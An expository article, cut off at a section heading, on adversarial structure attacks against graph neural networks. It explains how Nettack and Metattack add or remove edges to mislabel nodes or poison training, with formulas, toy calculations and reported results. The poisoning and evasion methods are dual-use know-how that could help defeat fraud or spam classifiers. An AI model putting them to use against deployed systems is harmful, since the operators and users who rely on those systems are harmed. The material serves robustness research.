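# Adversarial structure attacks on graph neural networks: Nettack, Metattack and the work that followed

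## Node classification on graphs and the attacker's options

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data made up of nodes and links. It computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, so the prediction for one node depends partly on others. Günnemann's *Graph Neural Networks* lists molecular property prediction, cancer classification and fraud detection among the uses of GNNs.

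A structure attack adds or removes a few links to make the predictions wrong. Two of the earliest structure attacks on GNNs came from the Technical University of Munich. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which targets the prediction for a single node. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which lowers accuracy across a whole graph. Both papers were motivated by how easy it is to inject false data on the web, where many of these graphs come from. For example, a spammer can befriend strangers, and a fraudster can post reviews.

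### A citation graph and the network that classifies it

In a citation graph, each node is a research paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where a citation joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. Experiments usually ignore the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric. A node's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper's abstract. The feature matrix $X$ stores them as zeros and ones, with a row for every paper and a column for every word. A few of the papers are labelled by topic (neural networks, theory, probabilistic models and so on), and node classification is the task of inferring the topics of the rest.

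The standard model for this is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) proposed in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its two-layer form is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The learned weights $W^{(0)}$ turn each paper's word list into a short vector, 16 numbers long in Kipf and Welling's citation experiments. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces that vector with a weighted sum of the paper's own vector and its neighbours' vectors. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second set of weights, $W^{(1)}$, produces one score per topic, and the second $\hat{A}$ mixes those scores among neighbours. Softmax then converts each paper's scores into probabilities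 that add up to one. Because the mixing happens twice, the prediction for a paper depends on everything within two citations of it.

Most of what an attacker can exploit is in $\hat{A}$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every paper to itself, so its own words stay in the sum. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, including that extra link. Dividing by the square roots of the degrees gives the link between papers $u$ and $v$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$, so a link to a paper with few connections weighs more than a link to one with many.

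For example, a paper with three citation links has $\tilde{d} = 4$, and its own words enter the sum with weight 0.25. If an attacker links it to an obscure paper that had a single link before, the degrees rise to 5 and 3. The weight on the first paper's own words falls to 0.20, and the obscure paper's words enter with weight $1/\sqrt{15}$, about 0.26. In that mixing step, the fake citation counts for more than the first paper's own words. If the attacker had picked a survey with 99 links instead, the survey's words would have entered with a weight of only about 0.04.

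Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the sum of $-\ln Z_{v,c_v}$ over every labelled paper $v$ with true topic $c_v$. Unlabelled papers have no terms in this loss, but their words and links enter the sums from which the network computes $Z_{v,c_v}$ for the labelled papers.

Using the links improves classification accuracy. On Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy with the GCN and 55.1% with a network that had the same features but no links. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the figures were 70.3% and 46.5%. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar gap, 79.8% against 55.9% for two-layer networks. With only one layer, the accuracies were 70.8% and 53.1%, so a single round of mixing gives most of the gain.

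### Why one node can change the prediction for another

Averaging over neighbours helps because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily, and the opposite tendency is heterophily. Kipf and Welling avoided relying entirely on homophily, and criticised older methods that penalise a model whenever linked nodes get different outputs, because an edge need not mean similarity. Still, a GCN averages over a node's neighbours, and on a citation graph this works largely because they are alike.

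Node classification is also usually transductive, meaning that the unlabelled papers, with their words and citations, are already in the graph at training time and only their labels are missing. In the more familiar inductive setting, the test examples arrive after training.

Both facts undermine the assumption, behind most work on adversarial examples, that data points are independent. If photographs are independent, an attacker who wants a trained classifier to mislabel one has to alter that photograph. In a citation graph, the attacker can instead alter a neighbour, whose words and links feed into the target's sum. Homophily gives the neighbour its influence, because the network learns during training to rely on neighbours. Transductive learning adds another route. Rewiring unlabelled papers within two links of a labelled one changes the training loss and therefore the learned weights,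 which can shift predictions anywhere in the graph. Zügner and Günnemann describe the use of neighbourhood information as both a core strength of these models and a major vulnerability.

### The attacker's four choices

Attackers in this literature mostly change edges, but some also change features, which makes theirs a feature attack. A budget $\Delta$ caps the number of changes, with each added or removed edge and each altered feature counting as one. Within that budget, an attacker must choose when to attack, how many nodes to target, which nodes to modify, and what information to use.

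Timing separates evasion from poisoning. In an evasion attack the graph changes after training, while the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack the graph changes before training, and the model learns from the altered version. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover both with one formula, which in simplified notation reads

$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}\left(f_{\theta}(G')\right).$$

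Here $\Phi(G)$ is the set of allowed altered graphs, $\hat{G}$ is the one the attacker picks, $f$ is the classifier and $\theta$ is its weights. The attack is evasion if $G'$ is the original graph and poisoning if $G'$ is $\hat{G}$. Poisoning is much harder to solve because every candidate graph leads to a different trained model.

Zügner and colleagues considered evasion unrealistic for transductive learning because the test nodes take part in training, so anyone who tampers with them also tampers with the training data. This is true when the operator retrains the model on each new version of the graph. But if a firm trains a model once and then applies it to a social network that changes daily, attackers have many opportunities for evasion. Sun and colleagues note that such inductive uses are common in practice, although few studies cover them.

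Attackers also differ in how much damage they want. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node. For example, an author might want a single paper filed under another topic. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over all the test nodes, regardless of which wrong topic each paper is assigned. This takes a larger budget, because a handful of edges may be enough to change one prediction but will barely change the average over two thousand.

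A targeted attacker can act on the target node itself or go through other nodes. Zügner and colleagues formalise this with a set of attacker nodes, requiring every altered feature to belong to a node in the set and every altered edge to touch one. They call the attack direct if the set contains only the target, and an influencer attack if the target lies outside it. In their example, a fraudster manipulates hijacked accounts to change the prediction for another account that he does not control. Influencer attacks have no counterpart in evasion attacks on independent data.

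An attacker may know about both the data and the model. In their main experiments, the Munich researchers gave the attacker all of the data: the features, the edges and the labels of the training nodes. They justified this as a worst case, which is sensible for a defender to study, and also ran tests in which the attacker had only part of the graph. They assumed much less knowledge of the model. The Metattack attacker knows neither the type of classifier nor its weights, so it trains a simpler surrogate model in the hope that edges which harm the surrogate will also harm the actual classifier.

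### Why gradient methods for images do not carry over

The standard attack on an image classifier computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. This works because pixel values are practically continuous. But an entry of a graph's adjacency matrix is either zero or one, so the attacker can only add or remove a whole edge, such as a citation.

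An attacker can treat the entries of $A$ as real numbers and compute the gradient, but the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and the attacker has to add or remove a whole edge. When Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient for individual edges with the actual change in loss after flipping them, the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. The fake citation in the example above suggests one reason. Adding a full edge changes the degrees of both papers and therefore all the weights around them, and the gradient at zero captures this effect poorly.

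Exhaustive search is also impractical for all but the smallest budgets. Ignoring symmetry, there are $\binom{N^2}{\Delta}$ ways to make $\Delta$ changes to a graph of $N$ nodes, which Zügner and Günnemann write as $O(N^{2\Delta})$. A graph of 2,810 papers has 3,946,645 distinct pairs of papers, and the attacker can flip any of them. Searching every single flip is easy, but two flips allow about 7.8 trillion combinations, and five allow roughly $8 \times 10^{30}$. Even a direct attack, in which every flip must touch the target, leaves more than $10^{15}$ sets of five. In a poisoning attack, properly checking each set requires training a model from scratch.

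Defining a small change is also difficult, because people cannot look at a graph of thousands of nodes and judge whether it still seems normal, as they can with an altered image.

### The graphs that most studies use

The great majority of results in this field come from a few small graphs. Sun and colleagues found that most papers on attacks and defences concern node-level tasks, specifically transductive node classification. The Nettack and Metattack papers share three datasets, and both keep only each graph's largest connected component, the largest part in which a path joins every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann report the sizes below. The last column is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

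| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Links per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 27.4 |

Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation graphs like the one in the example. Cora-ML is easy to confuse with the Cora graph used by Kipf and Welling, which has 2,708 nodes and a vocabulary of 1,433 words, and accuracies on the two can't be compared directly. The nodes in PolBlogs are political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election, labeled liberal or conservative, and the edges are the hyperlinks between them. The nodes have no features, so a classifier can use only the links.

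The average Citeseer paper has fewer than four links (last column), so two or three fake ones greatly change its neighbourhood. The same number would only slightly change that of a typical political blog. Labels are also scarce. The Nettack experiments label 20% of the nodes (half of that for validation), and the Metattack experiments label 10%. Zügner and Günnemann also tried PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, but real social networks can have millions.

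### Before 2018

Few studies of attacks on graph data existed before Nettack. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) lists those known at the time, and only three predate 2018. Two of the three are closely related to later work.

Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, studied how to label linked objects using both their attributes and their relationships. They built on the associative Markov network, a statistical model that scores a complete set of labels. The score rises when an object's attributes fit its label and when linked objects share a label, so the model assumes homophily. Torkamani and Lowd trained the model to withstand the worst change an adversary could make to a fixed number of binary attributes, and showed that a convex program finds the best weights in polynomial time.

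Their adversary could not change the links. In a university report of the same title, Torkamani (2013) explained that allowing such changes would break the structure that keeps the problem convex, because an edge does not favour either class by itself but only makes two labels more likely to agree. He left edge changes to future work.

In the same report, Torkamani concluded that relational classifiers are "potentially more vulnerable" than others. He compared his new method, which used links and trained against the adversary, with an ordinary associative Markov network and two classifiers that ignored links, one of them adversarially trained. In one test, on the political blogs with words from crawls made in 2012, the ordinary network did better than the adversarially trained classifier without links when attacks were weak. As the attack budget grew, the network's error jumped, and in one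 or two of the eight cross-validation folds it did worse than even the plain classifier without links. By then the attacker had caused enough mistakes to make the links themselves misleading. Torkamani's own method held up well, and random changes of the same size hardly hurt any of the four.

*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) does let the attacker change edges, but its target is a different kind of system, Pleiades, which detects malware from failed lookups in the domain name system (DNS). Some malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them until one works. Pleiades builds a graph of computers and the domains they look up, then groups domains that the same infected machines query.

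Chen and colleagues defeated the clustering in two ways. In targeted noise injection, the malware matches every real query with a query to an unrelated domain, which fills the resulting cluster with noise. In the small community attack, the attacker breaks the infected part of the graph into pieces so small that the clustering scatters them or merges them with unrelated data. Attackers who knew nothing about the network beyond their own infected machines made 84% of the clusters too noisy to be useful and evaded clustering 75% of the time. Simple defences cut these figures to 0.2% and 25%.

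Chen and colleagues divided the attacker's knowledge in the opposite way from the Munich group. Their attackers always know the algorithm and its settings, which are often public, but differ in how much of the graph they know. This assumption is probably more realistic for network security. However, Chen and colleagues designed their attacks by hand around known weaknesses of clustering instead of searching for the most damaging edges, and they did not train a classifier on the altered graph.

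When Zügner and colleagues turned to GNNs, they called the outcome "not foreseeable". A prediction that draws on many nodes might be harder to upset than one that rests on a single node. But information also spreads along the links, so a manipulation in one place might affect many others. Torkamani's curves showed some sign of both effects, since links helped under weak attacks and hurt under strong ones, but they came from a different model and an attacker who could not change any links.

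## How Nettack attacks a single node

Nettack takes a graph, a target node and a budget, and produces an altered graph that should make a classifier mislabel the target. In outline, it tries every permitted single change on a simplified model of the classifier, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The method is practical because each trial takes very little computation.

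### The two-level problem

Let $t$ be the target and $c_t$ the class that the attacker wants it to lose, which can be its true label or the classifier's current prediction. Ideally, Zügner and colleagues would like to solve

$$\max_{(A',X')\in\Phi}\ \max_{c\neq c_t}\ \left(\ln Z^*_{t,c}-\ln Z^*_{t,c_t}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z^*=f_{\theta^*}(A',X'),\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;A',X').$$

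The set $\Phi$ contains the altered graphs the attacker is allowed to produce. Each graph must stay within the budget, and every change in it must touch an attacker node. It must also pass two tests, one on node degrees and one on which words occur together, intended to keep the changes from looking suspicious. The quantity in brackets is the log-probability of a wrong class minus that of $c_t$. If it is above zero for any wrong class, the classifier no longer assigns the target to $c_t$.

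Like any poisoning problem, this one has two levels, a search over graphs and the training of a classifier on each of them.

Nettack avoids the repeated training by fitting a surrogate model once, on the unaltered graph, and holding its weights fixed throughout the search. In a 2019 summary of the work, Zügner and colleagues acknowledge that this is an easier problem than the original one. The search amounts to an evasion attack on the surrogate, and the experiments then test its output as a poisoning attack on other models. The poisoning attack is not guaranteed to work, because a model trained on the altered graph could learn weights that discount the fake links. Zügner and colleagues warn in the slides for their 2018 conference talk that retraining can restore the correct prediction.

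### The surrogate model

The surrogate is the two-layer GCN with the ReLU removed. Without a nonlinearity between them, the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$:

$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\hat{A}XW^{(0)}W^{(1)}\right)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2XW\right).$$

On a citation graph, $W$ has one row for each word and one column for each topic, and each entry is how much a word counts for or against a topic. The product $XW$ gives each paper a score per topic based only on its own words. Multiplying by $\hat{A}^2$ mixes those scores over all papers within two citations. The resulting model is a linear classifier applied to smoothed word counts, but it still passes information along links in the same way as a GCN.

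The softmax can go as well. It subtracts the same normalising term from the log-probability of every class, and this term cancels when the attacker compares two classes. The attacker can therefore work with the surrogate loss

$$\mathcal{L}_s(A,X)=\max_{c\neq c_t}\left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{t,c}-\left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{t,c_t},$$

which is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of $c_t$. A positive value means that the surrogate misclassifies the target.

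Fitting $W$ takes only the graph and the training labels, so the attacker never has to query the real classifier.

### Scoring the edges

Nettack starts each round by listing the edge flips (additions or removals) it can still make. In a direct attack, the list contains every node pair that includes the target and whose flip passes the degree test. Nettack scores each flip by the value $\mathcal{L}_s$ would take if the attacker made only that flip.

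While Nettack scores edges, the words and the weights stay the same, so it computes $XW$ once and treats it as a constant. Only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ varies from one candidate to the next. The entry for the target $t$ and another node $v$ is

$$\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{tv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t\tilde{d}_v}}\sum_k\frac{\tilde{a}_{tk}\,\tilde{a}_{kv}}{\tilde{d}_k},$$

where $\tilde{a}$ marks the links of the graph, including each node's link to itself, and $\tilde{d}$ is the degree with that extra link. The sum runs over all two-step routes from $t$ to $v$. A route through a middle node $k$ counts for less when $k$ has many links, because $k$ spreads its weight over all of them.

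Flipping the edge between two nodes $p$ and $q$ changes only their two degrees, and it creates or destroys only routes that have $p$ or $q$ in the middle. All the other terms in the sum stay as they were. Nettack can therefore take the old entry, subtract the old terms for $p$ and $q$, add the new ones and rescale:

$$\left[\hat{A}'^2\right]_{tv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}'_t\tilde{d}'_v}}\left(\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t\tilde{d}_v}\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{tv}-\sum_{k\in\{p,q\}}\frac{\tilde{a}_{tk}\tilde{a}_{kv}}{\tilde{d}_k}+\sum_{k\in\{p,q\}}\frac{\tilde{a}'_{tk}\tilde{a}'_{kv}}{\tilde{d}'_k}\right).$$

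Primes mark the values after the flip. Zügner and colleagues prove an equivalent but longer formula that treats the self-links separately. With either formula, updating one entry takes a few additions and divisions regardless of the size of the graph, which is what "constant time" means here. The result is also exact, so Nettack can compute precisely how each flip would affect the surrogate.

### Scoring the words

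Words are easier, because the surrogate is linear in $X$. Let $c$ be the wrong class that currently scores highest for the target. The effect of word $i$ in node $u$ on the gap between $c$ and $c_t$ is

$$\Upsilon_{ui}=\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{tu}\left(W_{ic}-W_{ic_t}\right).$$

The first factor is the weight of node $u$ in the target's sum, and the second is how strongly the word counts towards the wrong class. Changing a word helps the attacker if $\Upsilon_{ui}$ is positive and the node lacks the word, or if $\Upsilon_{ui}$ is negative and the node has it. Nettack picks the permitted change with the largest helpful effect and adds the size of that effect to the current loss.

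The function is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere and the gradient $\Upsilon_{ui}$ correctly predicts the effect of changing a feature from zero to one. Nettack makes one small approximation by fixing the wrong class $c$ before it chooses a word, since another word might have done more damage by promoting a different class.

### The greedy choice

Nettack then compares the best edge change with the best word change, makes whichever gives the higher loss, and recomputes the scores on the updated graph for the next round. Edge and word changes count toward the same budget, and the search stops when the budget is used up.

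This search is called greedy because it always picks the change with the largest immediate gain. It never looks ahead or reconsiders an earlier change, so it can miss a set of changes that would do more damage together. Zügner and colleagues present it as an approximation and give no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible attack.

### A toy case

A graph of a few nodes is enough to follow the arithmetic. There are two classes, and each node has a value equal to the score for the other class minus the score for the target's true class, both computed from that node's own words. The target has one neighbour, and both nodes have a value of −1. The graph also contains some isolated nodes. This example leaves out changes to words and the two tests for suspicious changes.

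Counting self-links, the target and its neighbour each have degree 2. The target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ has entries of ½ for itself and ½ for the neighbour, so the surrogate loss is −1 and the surrogate classifies the target correctly.

Now let the attacker link the target to an isolated node that scores +3. The target's degree rises to 3, the new node's degree rises from 1 to 2, and the neighbour's degree stays at 2. The update formula gives the neighbour's new weight. The old entry of ½ times $\sqrt{2\cdot2}$ is 1. The route that stays at the target for one step used to contribute ½ and now contributes ⅓, which leaves ⅚. Dividing by $\sqrt{3\cdot2}$ gives 0.340. In the same way, the new node gets a weight of 0.340 and the target itself gets 0.444. The loss becomes

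$$-0.444-0.340+3\times0.340\approx+0.24,$$

and one fake link has flipped the prediction. The table compares this with some alternatives.

| Change to the graph | Surrogate loss for the target |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| Delete the real link | −1.00 |
| Link the target to a node that scores +3 | +0.24 |
| Link the neighbour to that node instead | −0.26 |
| Link the target to one node that scores +1 | −0.44 |
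| Link the target to two such nodes | −0.17 |
| Link the target to three such nodes | +0.003 |

Deleting the real link doesn't help the attacker, because the target then keeps only its own score, which is also −1. If the isolated nodes score just +1, the attacker needs three new links to get barely past zero.

Linking the neighbour to the strong node is an influencer attack because it does not change the target's own links. The strong node is now two steps from the target and has a weight of only 0.167 in the target's sum. The loss rises from −1 to −0.26, but the prediction stays correct, whereas linking the strong node directly to the target makes the prediction wrong.

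The case with the +1 nodes also shows why Nettack rescores every candidate in each round. Nettack first adds a link to a +1 node, for a loss of −0.44. In the second round, the best option is to delete the real link, which would have gained nothing in the first. This brings the loss to zero, because the target then averages its own −1 with the fake neighbour's +1, while a second fake link would only bring it to −0.17. Adding another fake link in the third round raises the loss to +0.24, which is higher than the loss from the three additions in the table.

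### Running time

The total running time is

$$O\left(\Delta\cdot|\mathcal{A}|\cdot(N\cdot h_t+D)\right).$$

Nettack runs for $\Delta$ rounds. In each round, it considers adding or removing a link between each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ attacker nodes and any of the $N$ nodes. Scoring one such flip requires updating up to $h_t$ entries, where $h_t$ is the number of nodes within two links of the target. Nettack also considers $D$ words for each attacker node, which takes constant time per word. The two tests for suspicious changes can also be done in constant time, so they don't increase the order of growth.

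In a direct attack on Cora-ML, the target can gain or lose a link to any of 2,809 other papers. Nettack trains only one model and scores each of these changes in every round, so five rounds take about 14,000 scores. An exhaustive search would have to compare more than $10^{15}$ sets of five flips. An attack through five influencers takes about 14,000 scores per round. Zügner and colleagues found that the running time grew in proportion to the number of changes and the number of influencers, and noted that the scoring is easy to spread over several processors.

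The factor $N$ makes the attack slow on larger graphs. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, timed direct attacks on 50 targets in Cora at about 20 seconds for one change per target and 63 seconds for five. On PubMed, which has about seven times as many nodes, the attacks took 7 and 29 minutes. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, the search for a single change took about 21 minutes.

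### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They randomly split each graph's nodes into labelled and unlabelled sets five times. For each split, they trained the surrogate and picked 40 targets from the test nodes that it classified correctly: the 10 with the largest classification margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. After each attack, they trained the real classifier from scratch ten times on the altered graph.

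The budget for each target was its degree plus two, because nodes with many links are harder to attack. This is a generous budget. For a paper with four citation links, the attacker gets six changes, enough to add six fake links or to delete all four real ones and add two fake ones. Six changes is tiny compared with the 7,981 edges in the whole graph, but very large compared with the target's four links.

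The experiments compared Nettack with two simpler direct attacks. One uses the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, adapted to flip whole edges. The other links the target to random nodes from other classes. The influencer version of Nettack could change only five nodes, picked at random from the target's neighbourhood.

The table shows the share of targets that each model classifies correctly after the attack and retraining. The share without an attack is higher than the usual accuracy on these graphs because the surrogate had classified every target correctly.

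| Graph | Model | No attack | Nettack, direct | Gradient | Random links | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
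| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

These numbers come from the 2018 conference poster by Zügner and colleagues. The table in the paper appears to swap the unattacked figures for Column Networks and DeepWalk. The 2019 summary revises a few entries, including the influencer attack on the GCN on Cora-ML, which changes from 0.67 to 0.64. There is also some doubt about the graph, because their slides list Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 words. These sizes do not match the paper, and the vocabulary is that of the other Cora graph. These discrepancies do not affect the main finding.

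On Cora-ML, Nettack cuts the GCN's accuracy on target nodes from 90% to 1%. A random attack with the same budget, which only adds links between nodes of different classes, leaves accuracy at 61%, even though each target ends up with more fake neighbours than real ones. Much of Nettack's effect therefore comes from choosing the links well.

Retraining gives the GCN little protection against direct attacks. When Zügner and colleagues compared evasion with poisoning on Cora-ML, the GCN misclassified nearly every directly attacked target in both settings. They conclude that the linear surrogate with fixed weights is a good enough stand-in for a nonlinear model trained on the altered graph. This is reasonable for direct attacks with a budget of this size, but the experiment doesn't show how much the fixed weights would weaken an attack limited to one or two changes.

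Nettack needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify a target node in Cora-ML. Changing edges did more damage than changing words, and changing both did the most.

### Influencer attacks and transfer to other models

Influencer attacks are much weaker. Under them, the GCN still classifies 67% of its targets correctly on Cora-ML and 62% on Citeseer. On PolBlogs they hardly work, lowering accuracy from 93% to 86%. The toy case suggests that this is because a fake node two steps from the target has far less weight than one next to it. The blogs in PolBlogs also have 27 links on average, so five compromised neighbours are a small part of most neighbourhoods, and they have no features, so the attacker can't change the influencers' words.

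Still, an influencer attack on Cora-ML makes the GCN misclassify about a quarter of the targets it would otherwise get right, without changing the targets themselves. An operator who inspects only a misclassified account would find nothing wrong with it.

The other two models show whether the damage carries over to classifiers that differ from the surrogate. A Column Network is another neural network that passes information between linked nodes. DeepWalk differs more from the surrogate because it learns a vector for each node from the links alone, and a separate logistic regression then classifies the vectors. When the target model was DeepWalk, the attacker could change only edges.

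The attack transferred unevenly across models. DeepWalk's accuracy on the target nodes fell almost as far as the GCN's, from 84% to 2% on Cora-ML, probably because the surrogate and DeepWalk both place a node near its neighbours, so a link that moves the target in one model also moves it in the other. Column Networks were less affected. They still classified 17% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on PolBlogs, though their accuracy on PolBlogs was only 63% without any attack.

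### Exact scores against gradients

The gradient attack looks nearly as effective as Nettack in some rows of the table. On Cora-ML, the GCN classifies 3% of targets correctly under the gradient attack and 1% under Nettack. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, both attacks have more changes than they need, so the results can't show much difference between them.

The comparison is also uneven where nodes have features, because the gradient attack changes only edges while Nettack can also change the features. The tests on PolBlogs and against DeepWalk are fairer because both attacks are limited to edges. On PolBlogs, the GCN classifies 41% of targets correctly after the gradient attack and 6% after Nettack. Adding random links between classes reduces this to 36%, so even that is more effective than the gradient attack. Against DeepWalk, Nettack is the more effective attack on all three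 graphs.

In the toy case, the gradient overestimates the effect of adding a whole link. The target has one real neighbour, and the candidate link connects it to an isolated node that scores +1. If the missing link is treated as a number that can grow smoothly from zero to one, the surrogate loss at zero rises with a slope of about 1.69. Extending that slope to a full link predicts a loss of +0.69, which would mean a flipped prediction, but the true loss after adding the link is −0.44. The attacker needs three links to flip the prediction.

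The slope is so steep at zero because the isolated node has no other links to share its weight, and rising degrees dilute its influence only as the new link grows. The error depends on the degrees of the nodes involved, so it can change how the attacker ranks the candidates. An error that was the same for all of them would matter little, since the attacker only needs the ranking. Nettack's update formula avoids the problem, at least on the surrogate, by including the new degrees.

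### Target degree and partial knowledge

Zügner and colleagues also broke the results down by the target's degree.

| Target's degree | Correct without attack | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6–10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11–20 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21–100 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Over 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The Nettack paper interprets this as showing that well-connected nodes are slightly harder to attack. The size of the difference depends on the budget rule, which allows two more changes than the target has links. A target with 100 links gets 102 changes and a target with two links gets four, so the table is little guide to how a few edge changes would affect a well-connected node. These figures are from 2018, and later tests with small fixed budgets found weaker effects. Ngo and colleagues found that one edge change makes a tuned GCN misclassify about 30% of Cora targets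 without retraining and 33% with it, and that high-degree targets resist far better than the rest.

A last experiment dropped the assumption that the attacker sees the whole graph. The researchers gave Nettack only the part of Cora-ML around the target, starting with its direct neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on up to a set size. Nettack used this part to train its surrogate and choose its changes. The researchers then copied the changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

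A direct attack still did substantial damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, although it took more changes than with full knowledge. This fits the structure of the surrogate, where the target's score depends only on nodes within two links, which are the first ones the attacker sees. The rest of the graph mainly provides more labels for fitting $W$ and a wider choice of nodes to link to. Influencer attacks, which are the hardest to trace back to the target, required seeing about 75% of the graph and making more changes.

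## How Metattack poisons training across the whole graph

Metattack is a global poisoning attack that calculates how changes to the graph alter the learned weights. Nettack can skip this calculation because a few fake links are enough to outweigh a single target's real neighbours. A global attacker has only a few hundred changes to spread over thousands of nodes, so most neighbourhoods stay as they were. Metattack instead does its damage through the learned weights, which all predictions share.

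### The two levels and the missing labels

Poisoning is a two-level problem. The attacker looks for the altered graph that gives the trained model the highest attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$, where the model is trained on that graph by minimising the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}$ on the labelled nodes. Ideally the attack loss would be the loss on the test nodes, but the attacker doesn't know their labels, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes.

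Meta-Train uses the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly on other nodes too. But an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still generalise poorly, so Meta-Train can miss some damaging graphs.

Meta-Self uses the unlabelled nodes, which are already in the graph in transductive learning. The attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph, records its predictions for the unlabelled nodes and treats them as the true labels. The attacker uses these predictions only in the attack loss, and the surrogate still trains only on the real labels, as the victim's model will.

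The surrogate is the same linear two-layer GCN that Nettack uses, except that it keeps the softmax.

### The graph as a hyperparameter

A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. One way to tune it is to differentiate through the whole training run. The resulting derivative, called a meta-gradient, shows how a small change in the setting would affect the loss after training. Engineers normally use it to reduce that loss, but Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as the hyperparameter and uses the meta-gradient to increase the loss.

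Earlier poisoning research had used a similar idea, back-gradient descent, which the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a way to approximate the two-level problem without explicitly solving the inner one. According to Zügner and Günnemann, a 2017 study that assumed independent data points used this method successfully against simple linear classifiers but reported little success against deep networks.

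To derive the meta-gradient, suppose that training takes $T$ steps of plain gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_t,A).$$

The initial weights $\theta_0$ are random and don't depend on the graph, but all later weights do. The attack loss after training therefore depends on $A$ in two ways. The trained model passes information along the edges when it makes predictions, and the edges also helped to determine its weights. The chain rule gives one term for each:

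$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

An attack with fixed weights has only the first term. Differentiating the update rule gives the missing factor in the second:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\left(\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}}{\partial A\,\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}\right),\qquad\frac{d\theta_0}{dA}=0.$$

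The first term inside the brackets is the direct effect of an edge on the current training step. The second is the edge's effect through the weights, which it has already changed in earlier steps. Applying this rule $T$ times, back to $\theta_0$, is called unrolling. Zügner and Günnemann unroll 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum.

### A case with one weight and one edge

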